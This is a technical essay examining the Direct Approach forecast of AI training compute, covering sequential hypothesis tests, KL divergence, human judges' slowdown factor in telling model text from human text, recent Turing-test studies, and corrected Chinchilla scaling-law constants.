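Setting E[N] to 5,600 gives D = 1.76/5,600, or about 0.00031 nats per token. The confidence level changes the result somewhat.

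| Rule for stopping | Numerator | Largest divergence that lasts 5,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 1.76 | 0.00031 |
| 95% confidence | 2.65 | 0.00047 |
| 99% confidence | 4.50 | 0.00080 |
| Liu's rule, odds of 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 0.00041 |

A more cautious judge makes the test easier for the model because the judge reads further before deciding. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate their derivation with 99% confidence but plot their results at 90%, and using 99% where 90% is intended allows 2.6 times too much divergence. Liu divides the whole boundary, ln 10, by the divergence. This raises the result by about a fifth because it omits the factor 2γ−1, which accounts for walks that end at the wrong boundary. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about k. Over Epoch's 80% interval for k, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the allowed divergence falls from 0.00088 to 0.000008.

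For the toy model, the formula gives 10.1 words, but the exact average is 14.1 because the total moves in steps of 0.693 nats. The judge can't stop at odds of 9 to 1 and must continue to 16 to 1. A model within 0.0003 nats of human text normally produces much smaller steps. If its mismatch is spread evenly over the tokens, a typical token moves the total by about 0.025 nats, so the judge stops very close to 9 to 1.

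Even so, a typical step is 80 times the average drift. Over a whole paper, the drift is 1.76 nats and the random variation is about 1.9, so chance affects a single paper's verdict about as much as the model's flaws do. If the mismatch is again spread evenly, about 37% of papers end before the judge reaches either boundary, which matches the earlier example of one blunder per paper. This is another reason to set k above the length of a paper.

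### Slips in the printed formulas

Several misprints in the report will trip anyone who programs the test directly from it. Corrected, its equations give the formula above.

- Equations 7 and 8 add log Λ to the log-odds that hypothesis 0 is true. Since the report defines Λ as p₁/p₀, they should subtract it.
- Equations 14 and 38 have a stray minus sign in the denominator and give a negative number of tokens.
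- The report introduces P(D)₁ as a probability of correct detection, but in the formulas for stopping time it has to be the false-alarm rate, 1−γ. A user who enters 0.9 for both P(D)₀ and P(D)₁ gets zero tokens.
- Equation 26 has log γ in place of log(γ/(1−γ)), which at 90% confidence means −0.11 instead of 2.20.
- The passage on language refers to equations 24 and 25 for the stopping time. Those divide compute between parameters and data, and the right ones are 13 and 14.

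Liu's essay is easier to follow but also contains small errors. As printed, its update rule adds probability ratios when it should multiply them or add their logarithms. In its example, a judge reading "my cat is technically" finds the first two words more likely to have come from a machine but concludes that the author is human.

### From independent tokens to language

Wald's test assumes independent samples, but in real text "York" is far more likely after "New" than elsewhere. The judge can handle this by using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each author was to write each token given all the text before it. The running total is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' probabilities of writing the whole text. It is harder to show that the total still grows at a steady rate.

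Barnett and Besiroglu get a steady rate by treating language as a stationary ergodic process. Stationary means that the statistics are the same wherever one starts reading. Ergodic means that one sufficiently long text displays all the variety of the language, so that an average over that text matches an average over all texts. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone who has only one speech, which listeners join at different points. For such a process the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, in its generalised form, gives

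−(1/n) ln m(X₁, …, Xₙ) → H(p, m) as n grows,

where m is any model of the text and H(p, m) its cross-entropy. Applying this to the human distribution and to the language model, and subtracting, shows that the evidence per token settles at the KL divergence. Barnett and Besiroglu then reuse the formula for independent samples. They acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back.

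The formula requires a weaker assumption than this. For any process, the average evidence after n tokens equals the sum of the average divergences at each position, so the divergence only has to stay about the same through a text and from one text to another. There is some indirect evidence on whether it changes through a text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured models' loss at each position in passages of Wikipedia, stories and code, averaging over 5,000 examples. On human text, the loss stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, but the passages stopped at 1,024 tokens, less than a fifth of the length of a paper.

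The second condition looks weaker, because a botany paper stays about botany however long it is. Suppose a model's divergence is 0.0001 nats per token in half of all fields and 0.0005 in the other half. The loss shows an average of 0.0003, so the formula predicts that the judge will need about 5,900 tokens to identify the model. The judge actually needs about 17,600 tokens in the first group of fields and 3,500 in the second. The average is higher than predicted, but in half of all fields the judge typically identifies the model before the end of a paper. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, objects more generally that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam don't draw from the same one. A forecaster therefore has to say which experts, in which field, the model must match.

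Research papers also depend on events outside the text. Almost nobody wrote "COVID-19" before 2020, and the term has been common since, so the statistics of medical writing depend on when it was written. Sempere wonders whether texts that contain new discoveries can be ergodic at all, and whether that would be over the texts people have written or over those they might write, which a language model can't train on.

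Like any judge who only reads, the ideal judge can be fooled by fabricated experiments. If a model invents measurements with the same frequencies as real ones, the divergence between its text and human text can be zero, and the judge then can't tell them apart. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) note in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* that practical fake-news detectors often check whether claims are true, and that nobody had yet worked out how to include such checks in the statistical theory. Their absence seems the most serious gap in the derivation, because the method uses papers as evidence of research.

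### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. D(human‖model) averages the evidence over text that humans write, and D(model‖human) averages it over text that the model writes. A model's k-performance is defined on the model's own text, where the judge gathers evidence at the rate D(model‖human), but training loss contains D(human‖model). Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation has separate formulas for human and model text, but a scaling law supplies only D(human‖model). Liu explicitly uses it in place of D(model‖human), because the two are nearly equal when the model is close enough to the human.

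The added training loss and the judge's evidence per token are often close, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a thousand tokens, human experts write it once in a billion, and the two are otherwise identical. The fault adds only 0.001 nats per token to the training loss, because human text almost never contains the nonsense and the model merely wastes a little probability on it. When the judge reads the model's own text, it gains 0.0128 nats of evidence per token, nearly 13 times as much. If the frequencies are reversed, so that the model almost never writes something humans write regularly, the added loss is nearly 13 times the evidence. Training loss is therefore much better at revealing what a model leaves out than what only the model would write.

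In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) avoid the problem by instead calculating how many tokens of human text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts it better. They divide the 95% numerator by the difference between the models' losses. The training loss gives the right average because the text is always human.

A model trains on human text but writes a long document by continuing its own text, so each small departure from human writing becomes part of the context for the next token. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed the effect in GPT-2 and an older recurrent network, whose text grew less predictable as it went on. Cao and colleagues then tested models of roughly 0.4 to 72 billion parameters and found that scale barely reduces the problem for prose. With the scaling exponent of −0.10 that they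 use as an illustration, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Code improved faster, with an exponent of about −0.3.

This suggests that a judge reading a model's long texts currently has more evidence than the loss implies, but this gap may not last. Cao and colleagues cite a theorem that if a model has divergence ε per token, its entropy at token t can differ from its loss by at most about ε + √(εt). For a text of fixed length, this limit approaches zero as ε does. If reducible loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts, the drift must eventually fall faster than it has so far.

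Developers usually stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which keeps long outputs coherent. But human writers do choose these tokens, so a judge who knows the cut-off can recognise a human as soon as one appears. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also makes output more predictable but raises the model's loss on human text. The Direct Approach therefore applies most directly to a raw model sampled without restrictions, which most people don't use.

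### Rare but glaring errors

The derivation assumed that the judge stops almost exactly on the boundary. Sempere objects that a model might be nearly indistinguishable from a person most of the time but occasionally make an error that no person would, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. One such error takes the judge from near-even odds to near-certainty, far past 90%.

Suppose a model writes exactly like a human expert except that, about once every 3,190 tokens on average, it makes an error no expert would make. Its divergence in the training direction is 1/3,190, or 0.00031 nats, so it just meets the target for 5,600 tokens.

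A judge reading this model's text usually stops at the first error. Each token without an error is slight evidence for a human author, and after 7,000 of them the judge is 90% sure that a human wrote the text and stops. The judge makes this mistake with one model text in nine. On average, the judge reads about 2,800 tokens of model text, half of what the formula predicts, but always reads 7,000 tokens of human text.

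So glaring errors can halve the horizon. To restore an average of 5,600 tokens on the model's text, such errors would have to be about half as frequent. The effect on a forecast is the same as doubling k, which is well within Epoch's uncertainty. This supports Sempere's view that the assumption probably doesn't introduce much error.

### Limits from the theory of detection

Researchers who study AI-text detection usually measure the difference between two sources with total variation distance (TV). It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, the best possible judge of a finished text is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), as Schnell explains. Unlike KL divergence, TV stays the same when the two sources are swapped.

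Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, uses it to argue that perfect detection becomes impossible as models approach human writing, and Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, derive a version for stretches of text. For a text of n tokens it gives

TV ≤ √(nD/2),

where D is the average divergence per token in the direction that training loss measures. This is useful for the Direct Approach because it holds whoever wrote the text. It doesn't require independent tokens or stationarity, and it covers glaring errors. For a model at the target of 0.00031 nats, the limits are as follows.

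| Text the judge reads | Highest possible accuracy under the inequality | Accuracy if the mismatch spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 560 tokens | 65% | 62% |
| 2,800 tokens | 83% | 75% |
| 5,600 tokens | 97% | 83% |

The inequality also gives a target that avoids most of the assumptions above. The divergence must be at most 0.00023 nats to guarantee that no judge who reads one whole paper is right more than 90% of the time. This is only about a quarter below the original figure, so the basic calculation depends less on its assumptions than one might expect.

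But the texts are hardly indistinguishable if a judge is right nearly 90% of the time. To guarantee accuracy of no more than 60%, the divergence must be at most 0.000014 nats, 22 times lower than the target. In the original formula, this corresponds to a k of about 123,000 tokens, close to the 85th percentile of Epoch's distribution. A forecaster who takes "indistinguishable" literally should start from that value, even for a single paper.

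Two papers seem to contradict each other on how well a judge can detect machine text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a detector's AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. At a TV of 0.1 the limit is about 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a judge can collect more text. If the sources differ at all, the TV between collections of their text approaches 1 as the collections grow. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

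Both are right, and the Direct Approach combines them by working out how much text a judge needs to tell the model from a human at a given similarity. Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single sample. This agrees with Wald's formula when differences are small and spread over the text, because KL divergence then grows with the square of δ. But they state this number as a requirement, which is too strong, because the judge needs only about 1/δ samples when the difference consists of rare errors that no human makes. With one such error per thousand samples, the judge needs thousands of samples instead of a million.

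Varshney and colleagues came closest to the Direct Approach, three years before it. They considered a detector that keeps the rate of false accusations below a fixed limit, as does the one in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026). They showed that for long texts, the detector's chance of missing machine text shrinks as e^(−nD), where n is the length of the text and D is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. A model with lower perplexity is therefore harder to catch, and D is the same divergence that appears in the training loss. Barnett and Besiroglu turned this relation into the length of text a judge must read, then connected that length to compute.

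All these results assume that the judge fully knows both distributions. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a method that doesn't need this assumption. The detector scores each text and places imaginary bets that the source's average score differs from that of known human writing. It flags the source as a machine once its winnings pass a preset level, which keeps the chance of ever flagging a human below a chosen limit. If human and machine texts differ in average score, the detector eventually flags the machine, but how soon depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

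A judge's limited computing power also matters. Cao and Vempala proved that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose next k tokens no judge of bounded size can reliably tell from the training text. The model size their proof requires grows roughly with the cube of k. This supports the idea that next-token prediction can teach long-range coherence, although the proof concerns recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at a given size. They also show why judging can be far easier than writing. A model asked to complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" has to factor the number, while a judge only has to multiply the proposed factors together.

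A judge who can ask questions has a further advantage. The formula describes a judge who passively reads whatever text arrives, whereas the interrogator in Turing's imitation game chooses each question based on the last answer. Schnell points out that being able to choose questions can never make the best possible test less informative and may make it much more informative. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect a test to need fewer tokens if it concentrates on specialised knowledge. A model that lasts 5,600 tokens against the ideal reader might therefore fail much sooner against a judge who asks questions.

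## Adjusting for human judges

The ideal judge knows both probability distributions exactly, which no real reader does. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore replace that judge with a trained human, who needs s times as much text to become equally confident. Epoch's median for s, the slowdown factor, is 53.1, which raises the divergence allowed over a 5,600-token paper from 0.0003 to about 0.017 nats per token.

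### The slower judge

For each token, the human judge adds only 1/s of the ideal judge's evidence, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor (the ratio of the two authors' probabilities):

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor)/s.

With s = 2, reading "mat" in the toy example adds 0.347 nats instead of 0.693. The human's total therefore climbs 1/s as fast on average and takes about s times as many tokens to reach the boundary. At 90% confidence, the largest divergence that lasts k tokens becomes

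D = 1.76 × s / k,

which for s = 53.1 and k = 5,600 is 0.0167 nats.

The value of s comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch fitted a lognormal distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch calls s perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from generated text.

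| Judge | s | Largest divergence over 5,600 tokens | Excess over the 1.69-nat floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.02% |
| 15th percentile | 9.84 | 0.0031 | 0.2% |
| Median | 53.1 | 0.017 | 1% |
| 85th percentile | 290 | 0.091 | 5% |

### Missing evidence instead of underrating it

Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who gives evidence its full weight but notices only some of it. Someone checking whether a machine made a picture looks for obvious artefacts, although in theory a single odd pixel could settle the question. If the judge notices each token with probability f, the "attending fraction", the average gain per token is

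f × D + (1 − f) × 0 = fD.

This equals the slow judge's D/s when s = 1/f. A judge with s = 53.1 is equivalent, on average, to one who notices about one token in 53. (Anyone programming this from the report should count a token when the random draw falls below f. The sentence that introduces the rule has the inequality backwards.)

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the two models as interchangeable, but only the average gain per token is the same. A judge who notices one token in 53 and reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, because the evidence noticed favours one author by 9 to 1. If the judge instead shrinks every piece of evidence 53-fold, they report 90% confidence only when the true odds exceed 10^50 to 1, so they would almost never be wrong. They would also need about a quarter more tokens than the formula gives.

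Sempere finds the slowdown model irritating for a related reason: judges could notice their own slowness, estimate it and update faster. This seems right, since someone who is always correct when claiming 90% confidence should learn to decide sooner after a few rounds of feedback. A judge who overlooks evidence can't make the same correction, because they have no update from that evidence to scale up. So s is better thought of as the attending fraction.

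It is also the only version that most experiments can measure, because they usually show people a text of fixed length and ask for a guess. Dividing all the evidence by 53 doesn't change which author it favours, so a judge who was only slow would guess as well as the ideal one. If people guess worse, they must be missing evidence or misreading it.

### Weaker judges make the model cheaper

A larger permitted divergence means a less accurate model, which takes less compute to train, so a worse judge lowers the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. In Liu's simplified version of the Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.154, so allowing 53 times the divergence cuts the compute by about eleven orders of magnitude. The difference between the poll's 15th and 85th percentiles changes the compute estimate by more than nine orders of magnitude.

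A bound on competence probably shouldn't depend on how bad the judge is. A beginner at chess may be unable to tell a good club player from a grandmaster after 250 moves, but that doesn't make the club player a grandmaster. In the extreme case, a judge who can't read has an infinite s and would pass every model. Barnett links indistinguishability to competence by arguing that a judge could exploit any defect in the model's competence to identify it. This is true of an ideal judge, but it is true of a human only if the human notices the defects that matter.

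There is still a good case for some adjustment, because the ideal judge also uses differences unrelated to competence, such as a slightly unusual rate of semicolons. A model that differed from scientists only in its punctuation could do their work, and making it meet the ideal judge's standard would take a lot of unnecessary training.

s measures how much a judge overlooks, but not which differences the judge overlooks. Suppose 2% of a model's divergence comes from errors of reasoning and the rest from style. A referee who notices only the errors of reasoning has an s of 50, and so does a copy editor who notices only a few habits of style that also make up 2% of the divergence. Only getting past the referee is evidence that the model reasons well, yet the formula gives the same compute estimate for both judges. A forecaster who can't say which sort of judge s describes can set s to 1, which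 gives a much higher but safer bound.

### The experiment that would measure it

Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring s directly. Volunteers read a text written by either people or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word. They stop when they are 90% sure of the source. The experimenter pays them for deciding quickly and for being right about as often as they claim, and gives them enough practice to improve. s is the average number of tokens they read divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test with models of different quality would show whether s stays constant, as the method assumes and Barnett and Besiroglu predict.

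Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment by December 2026. Liu notes that it is hard in practice to calculate what the ideal judge would do. If a text contains the phrase "technically fork" and the human corpus never does, it is unclear what probability to give the human author. Barnett and Besiroglu's design avoids this problem by using only the average divergence, which is the model's loss minus the estimated entropy. However, any error in the entropy estimate then directly affects s. For a model with a reducible loss of 0.14 nats, misjudging the entropy by 0.05 nats would change s by more than a third.

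Liu suggests using two language models as the hidden authors, perhaps the same model with two settings for randomness, because the experimenter can then calculate every ratio exactly. In one version, subjects pay a few cents of play money for each further character, then divide their bankroll between the two sources. With the right price, they should stop at about 10 to 1. This experiment would measure precisely, but it would test a different skill, because people have read human writing all their lives and have no comparable experience of telling two settings of one model apart.

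### Estimates from the first chatbots

Without the experiment, people have inferred s from whatever was available. Liu used "Human or Not?", an online game from early 2023 in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Messages could be at most 100 characters long, and each side usually sent four or five. Liu's calculation has four steps:

1. Each side wrote about 30 to 50 tokens, by Liu's own count, and players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time.
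2. Those success rates correspond to odds between 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, or 0.41 to 0.85 nats. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token.
3. GPT-4, one of the models in the game, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Chinchilla law gives it a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, which is what an ideal judge would gain.
4. Dividing 0.14 by 0.03 and by 0.01 gives an s of 5 to 14.

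The second step overstates what the players learned. A player who is right 70% of the time should put odds of 7 to 3 on the chosen answer, but three times in ten the evidence has pointed to the wrong answer. A fairer conversion reverses the earlier calculation of the ideal judge's accuracy on a text of fixed length. If the evidence is spread evenly, a judge who is right a fraction A of the time has used 2z² nats, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction A of the area below it. That gives 0.13 nats for 60% accuracy and 0.55 for 70%, and raises s to between 8 and 55. The top of that range is close to Epoch's median.

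The estimate of s has two other problems. The game also used models from AI21 Labs and Cohere whose training compute is unknown, and if those models were weaker than GPT-4, s would be higher. Players could ask questions, which the judge in the formula can't do.

Barnett's forum post suggests a quicker way to choose s, by asking over what length an existing model already reasons coherently. The method gives the original Chinchilla model a horizon of about 75 tokens (roughly a tweet) at s = 10 and about 375 tokens (a short blog post) at s = 50. Someone who thought Chinchilla could manage the tweet but not the blog post would put s between 10 and 50. One reader of the post applied this to ChatGPT and judged that it clearly passed at tweet length, very probably passed for a short blog post and clearly failed for a research paper. The reader settled on a range of 25 to 75 for s, which moved the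 median forecast by only about a year.

This picks the s that makes the method agree with a forecaster's impression of current models, so s serves as a calibration constant more than a measurement of judges. That largely removes the worry about rewarding bad judges. But the result is then only as accurate as the forecaster's impression, and it assumes that a constant fitted at 75 tokens still holds at 5,600.

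### Turing tests with newer models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test closer to Turing's original design and published it in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their 284 participants each played eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and decided which was the person. The machines included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 405B and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

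Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused 557 pairs of these conversations to compare the human interrogators with automated judges. The interrogators had been right in 54.6% of the pairs overall. They were right 68.5% of the time against machines with no special instructions, but only 39.9% of the time against GPT-4.5 and Llama when those models were told to act like a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games and mostly answers in under five words. In the other 60% of those rounds, they picked the machine as the human.

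No value of s can account for that second result, because even a judge who overlooks nearly everything does no worse than a coin toss. Judges who do reliably worse must be taking signs of a model for signs of a human. The conversations did contain usable evidence, since GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked the right one in 89.4% of pairs and did about equally well against the persona. In UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones said it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". That is true for human interrogators over a few dozen words, but an ideal judge could still tell them apart.

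Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to determine whether the text contains too little evidence or the judge fails to use it. They recruited 3,824 people, who each read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Some had to pick the human answer and others the machine's. Averaged over the two tasks, their sensitivity corresponds to roughly 73% correct against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-5. A simple statistical classifier using 12 features of the writing, such as length, typos and punctuation, scored 98% and 92.5%.

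The classifier isn't an ideal judge, but it shows at least how much evidence a reader could have used. Comparing its scores with the human ones gives a minimum s of about 12 for GPT-4 and about 31 for GPT-5. These figures are rough, since the classifier was nearly perfect on GPT-4 and its true ability is hard to measure. Even so, they suggest that s rises as models improve, whereas the method holds it constant even for models far better than GPT-5. A rising s would make the compute requirement lower than the method estimates, because human readers would be falling further behind an ideal judge.

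Zhao and colleagues also found a likely cause. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges used length as a clue. GPT-5's answers were not unusually long, but judges still relied on length and made little use of punctuation and typos, which had become better clues. Frequent chatbot users had partly adjusted, though only when they were looking for the machine's answer.

### Readers who know what to look for

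The trained judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's definition is more like the people studied in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The study used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as *Scientific American*, and the other half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro from the same headlines. Readers labelled each article as human-written or AI-written, rated their confidence and explained their decision, and never learned whether they were right.

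Four readers who didn't use language models for writing identified 57% of the machine articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for machine text, so they were close to guessing. Five readers who regularly used the models for editing and writing were individually right about 91% of the time, and their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Four of the five had passed a screening test, and Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper limit of human ability.

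Calculating values of s from these results requires knowing how much evidence an ideal judge would have had. The following values apply Liu's figure of 0.14 nats per token to all the models.

| Judges | Text behind each verdict | Correct | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players of "Human or Not?" | 30 to 50 tokens of chat | 60–70% | 8 to 55 |
| Readers who don't write with AI | About 850 tokens | 52.5% | Over 1,000 |
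| Experienced readers, individually | About 975 tokens | 91% | About 40 |
| Five experienced readers, by majority | About 975 tokens | 99.7% | About 9 |

The experienced readers fit Epoch's distribution well, with individuals near its median and the panel near its 15th percentile. Ordinary readers are far outside it. So s depends on who the judges are and how many there are. Replacing one experienced reader with a panel of five divides s by about four, which raises the compute estimate by roughly four orders of magnitude although the model's task hasn't changed. Journals usually send a paper to several referees, so a panel may be the more natural choice for the worked example.

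Some experienced experts did worse when the model changed. One caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none after the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid the usual signs of machine text. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another relied on words that ChatGPT often uses and did worse on Claude, wrongly labelling 30% of the human articles in that round as machine-written.

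The experts' explanations also help show what judges overlook. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of cases and sentence structure in 36%. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers. Zhao and colleagues removed wrong answers before their test, so their judges couldn't use them as clues. People in both studies were therefore mostly judging the writing rather than the soundness of the content. The values of s describe how fast people notice a machine's style, and nobody has comparable figures for how fast a scientist notices its bad reasoning.

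### Why chat models make the inference shaky

Every value in the table is proportional to the 0.14 nats, and that figure is doubtful for these models. It comes from a scaling law for models trained only to predict text, but the people in these studies read text from chat models, whose extra training raises their loss on human text. If the true divergence were 0.5 nats, every implied s would be 3.6 times higher.

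Chat training also creates clues that a raw model wouldn't leave. Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. A reader who knows these habits can identify a chat model quickly but might be much slower with a raw one, which again suggests a higher s. But raw models tend to wander in long texts, which people may notice sooner than a chat model's polish. The newest models in the studies may also have a reducible loss below 0.14, which would lower s. These effects could easily shift the estimates tenfold, and it isn't clear in which direction. Running the proposed experiment on a raw model with a published loss would avoid most of the problem.

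### Judges who are wrong as well as slow

Sempere suspects that humans also have an error rate, and sometimes take evidence for one author as evidence for the other. The persona result and the outdated reliance on length support this. Russell and colleagues' weaker readers did little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5. This also suggests errors, because a judge who was merely slow would be underconfident.

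Mistaking which way the evidence points can make a judge look faster than they are. Suppose someone notices one token in ten and misreads two fifths of what they notice. The misread tokens cancel most of the others, so useful evidence accumulates at a fiftieth of the ideal rate. But the total still fluctuates and often reaches a boundary by chance. This judge claims 90% confidence after about 14 times as many tokens as the ideal judge needs, and is right only 61% of the time. An experimenter who recorded reading time alone would estimate s at 14 instead of 50, which is why the proposed experiment also has to reward accuracy.

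The method works only if judges become more accurate as they read more. A judge who misreads more than half of the evidence becomes less accurate instead. If evidence accumulates steadily, a judge who is right 60% of the time on one text should be right about 69% of the time on a text four times as long. Two studies looked for this kind of improvement and didn't find it. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tried to tell real social-media discussions from ones generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and the length of the conversation had no significant effect on their success. Hager and colleagues also found human interrogators near chance at most lengths, though their data included few very long conversations. Both studies used short texts and mostly untrained judges, so neither rules out that an expert could improve steadily over a whole paper. But they make it risky to assume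 that a value of s measured on a chat applies to a text of 5,600 tokens.

The worked example keeps s at 53.1 because this is Epoch's median and is close to the values for individual experienced readers. The target therefore stays at 0.017 nats. A forecaster who wants a panel of practised readers should use an s of about 10, which gives 0.003 nats. Neither value suits a judge who can rerun the paper's analysis. That judge might expose a fabricated result sooner than the ideal reader could, so the right s might even be below 1.

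## Calculating the training compute from a scaling law

For a human judge with Epoch's median slowdown factor, the model's text can diverge from human text by at most 0.017 nats per token. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law converts this target into about 2 × 10^31 FLOP of training compute, and a corrected version of the law gives about 2 × 10^29. Both estimates depend on the irreducible loss E, which researchers can only extrapolate. If E differs from the true entropy of text by 0.01 nats, the estimate can change several hundredfold.

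### From loss to compute

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results of the Chinchilla experiment with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. D now stands for data, and R will stand for the reducible loss, which the method reads as the KL divergence. The term with N is the loss from having too small a model, and the term with D is the loss from having too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

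Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative of the loss to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

which means that 1% more parameters and 1% more data would reduce the loss equally. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

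Barnett and Besiroglu print G without its exponent, but with these constants the slip only changes G from 1.34 to 1.20. Putting the best N and D back into the formula leaves a reducible loss of

R = 1071/C^0.1535,

which Liu rounds to 1070/C^0.154. Inverting it gives

C = (1071/R)^6.51.

For R = 0.0167, the ratio in brackets is about 64,000, and raising it to the power 6.51 gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP. With this much compute, the optimal model has 83 trillion parameters and is trained on 41 quadrillion tokens. For the ideal judge, R is 0.00031 and training requires about 4 × 10^42 FLOP.

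Because the exponent is large, small changes in the earlier steps greatly change the compute estimate. Doubling the length of text halves the permitted divergence, which multiplies the compute by 2^6.51, or about 90. Liu's rule of thumb is a hundred times the compute for twice the length. A text ten times as long requires more than six orders of magnitude more compute, and even a 10% increase in length nearly doubles the requirement. The relationship between compute and length is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, although they call it linear.

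### The error in the original fit

The two inventors of the Direct Approach later helped to show that the constants they had used were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed data from 245 of DeepMind's training runs, using a published chart that shows each run's loss by colour. They left out five outliers, fitted the same formula to the rest, and got noticeably different constants, for which they found two causes.

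One problem was rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens, the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13%. The other problem was that DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before finding the best fit. The original team confirmed this.

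DeepMind's published results had already shown signs of error. DeepMind reported that the exponent relating the best model size to compute lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would require more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The published constants also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, which is about what the corrected constants imply.

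| | Published | Unrounded | Corrected (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Reducible loss R | 1071/C^0.1535 | 1075/C^0.1548 | 2709/C^0.1783 |
| Compute for R = 0.0167 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 1.1 × 10^31 | 1.7 × 10^29 |

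Epoch's page for the interactive model also prints A as 306 instead of 406. Using 306 would cut the compute estimate by more than half.

The correction lowers the training compute required in the worked example by a factor of about 120, which brings the forecast dates forward. The reduction is larger for stricter tests.

| Test | Permitted R | Original law | Corrected law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, median human judge (s = 53.1) | 0.0167 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
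| Epoch's median length of 21,000 tokens, same judge | 0.0044 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| One paper, panel of practised readers (s = 10) | 0.0031 | 1 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^33 |
| One paper, ideal judge | 0.00031 | 4 × 10^42 | 8 × 10^38 |

Under the corrected law, doubling the length multiplies the required compute by about 50 instead of 90, and increasing the length tenfold raises it by 5.6 orders of magnitude.

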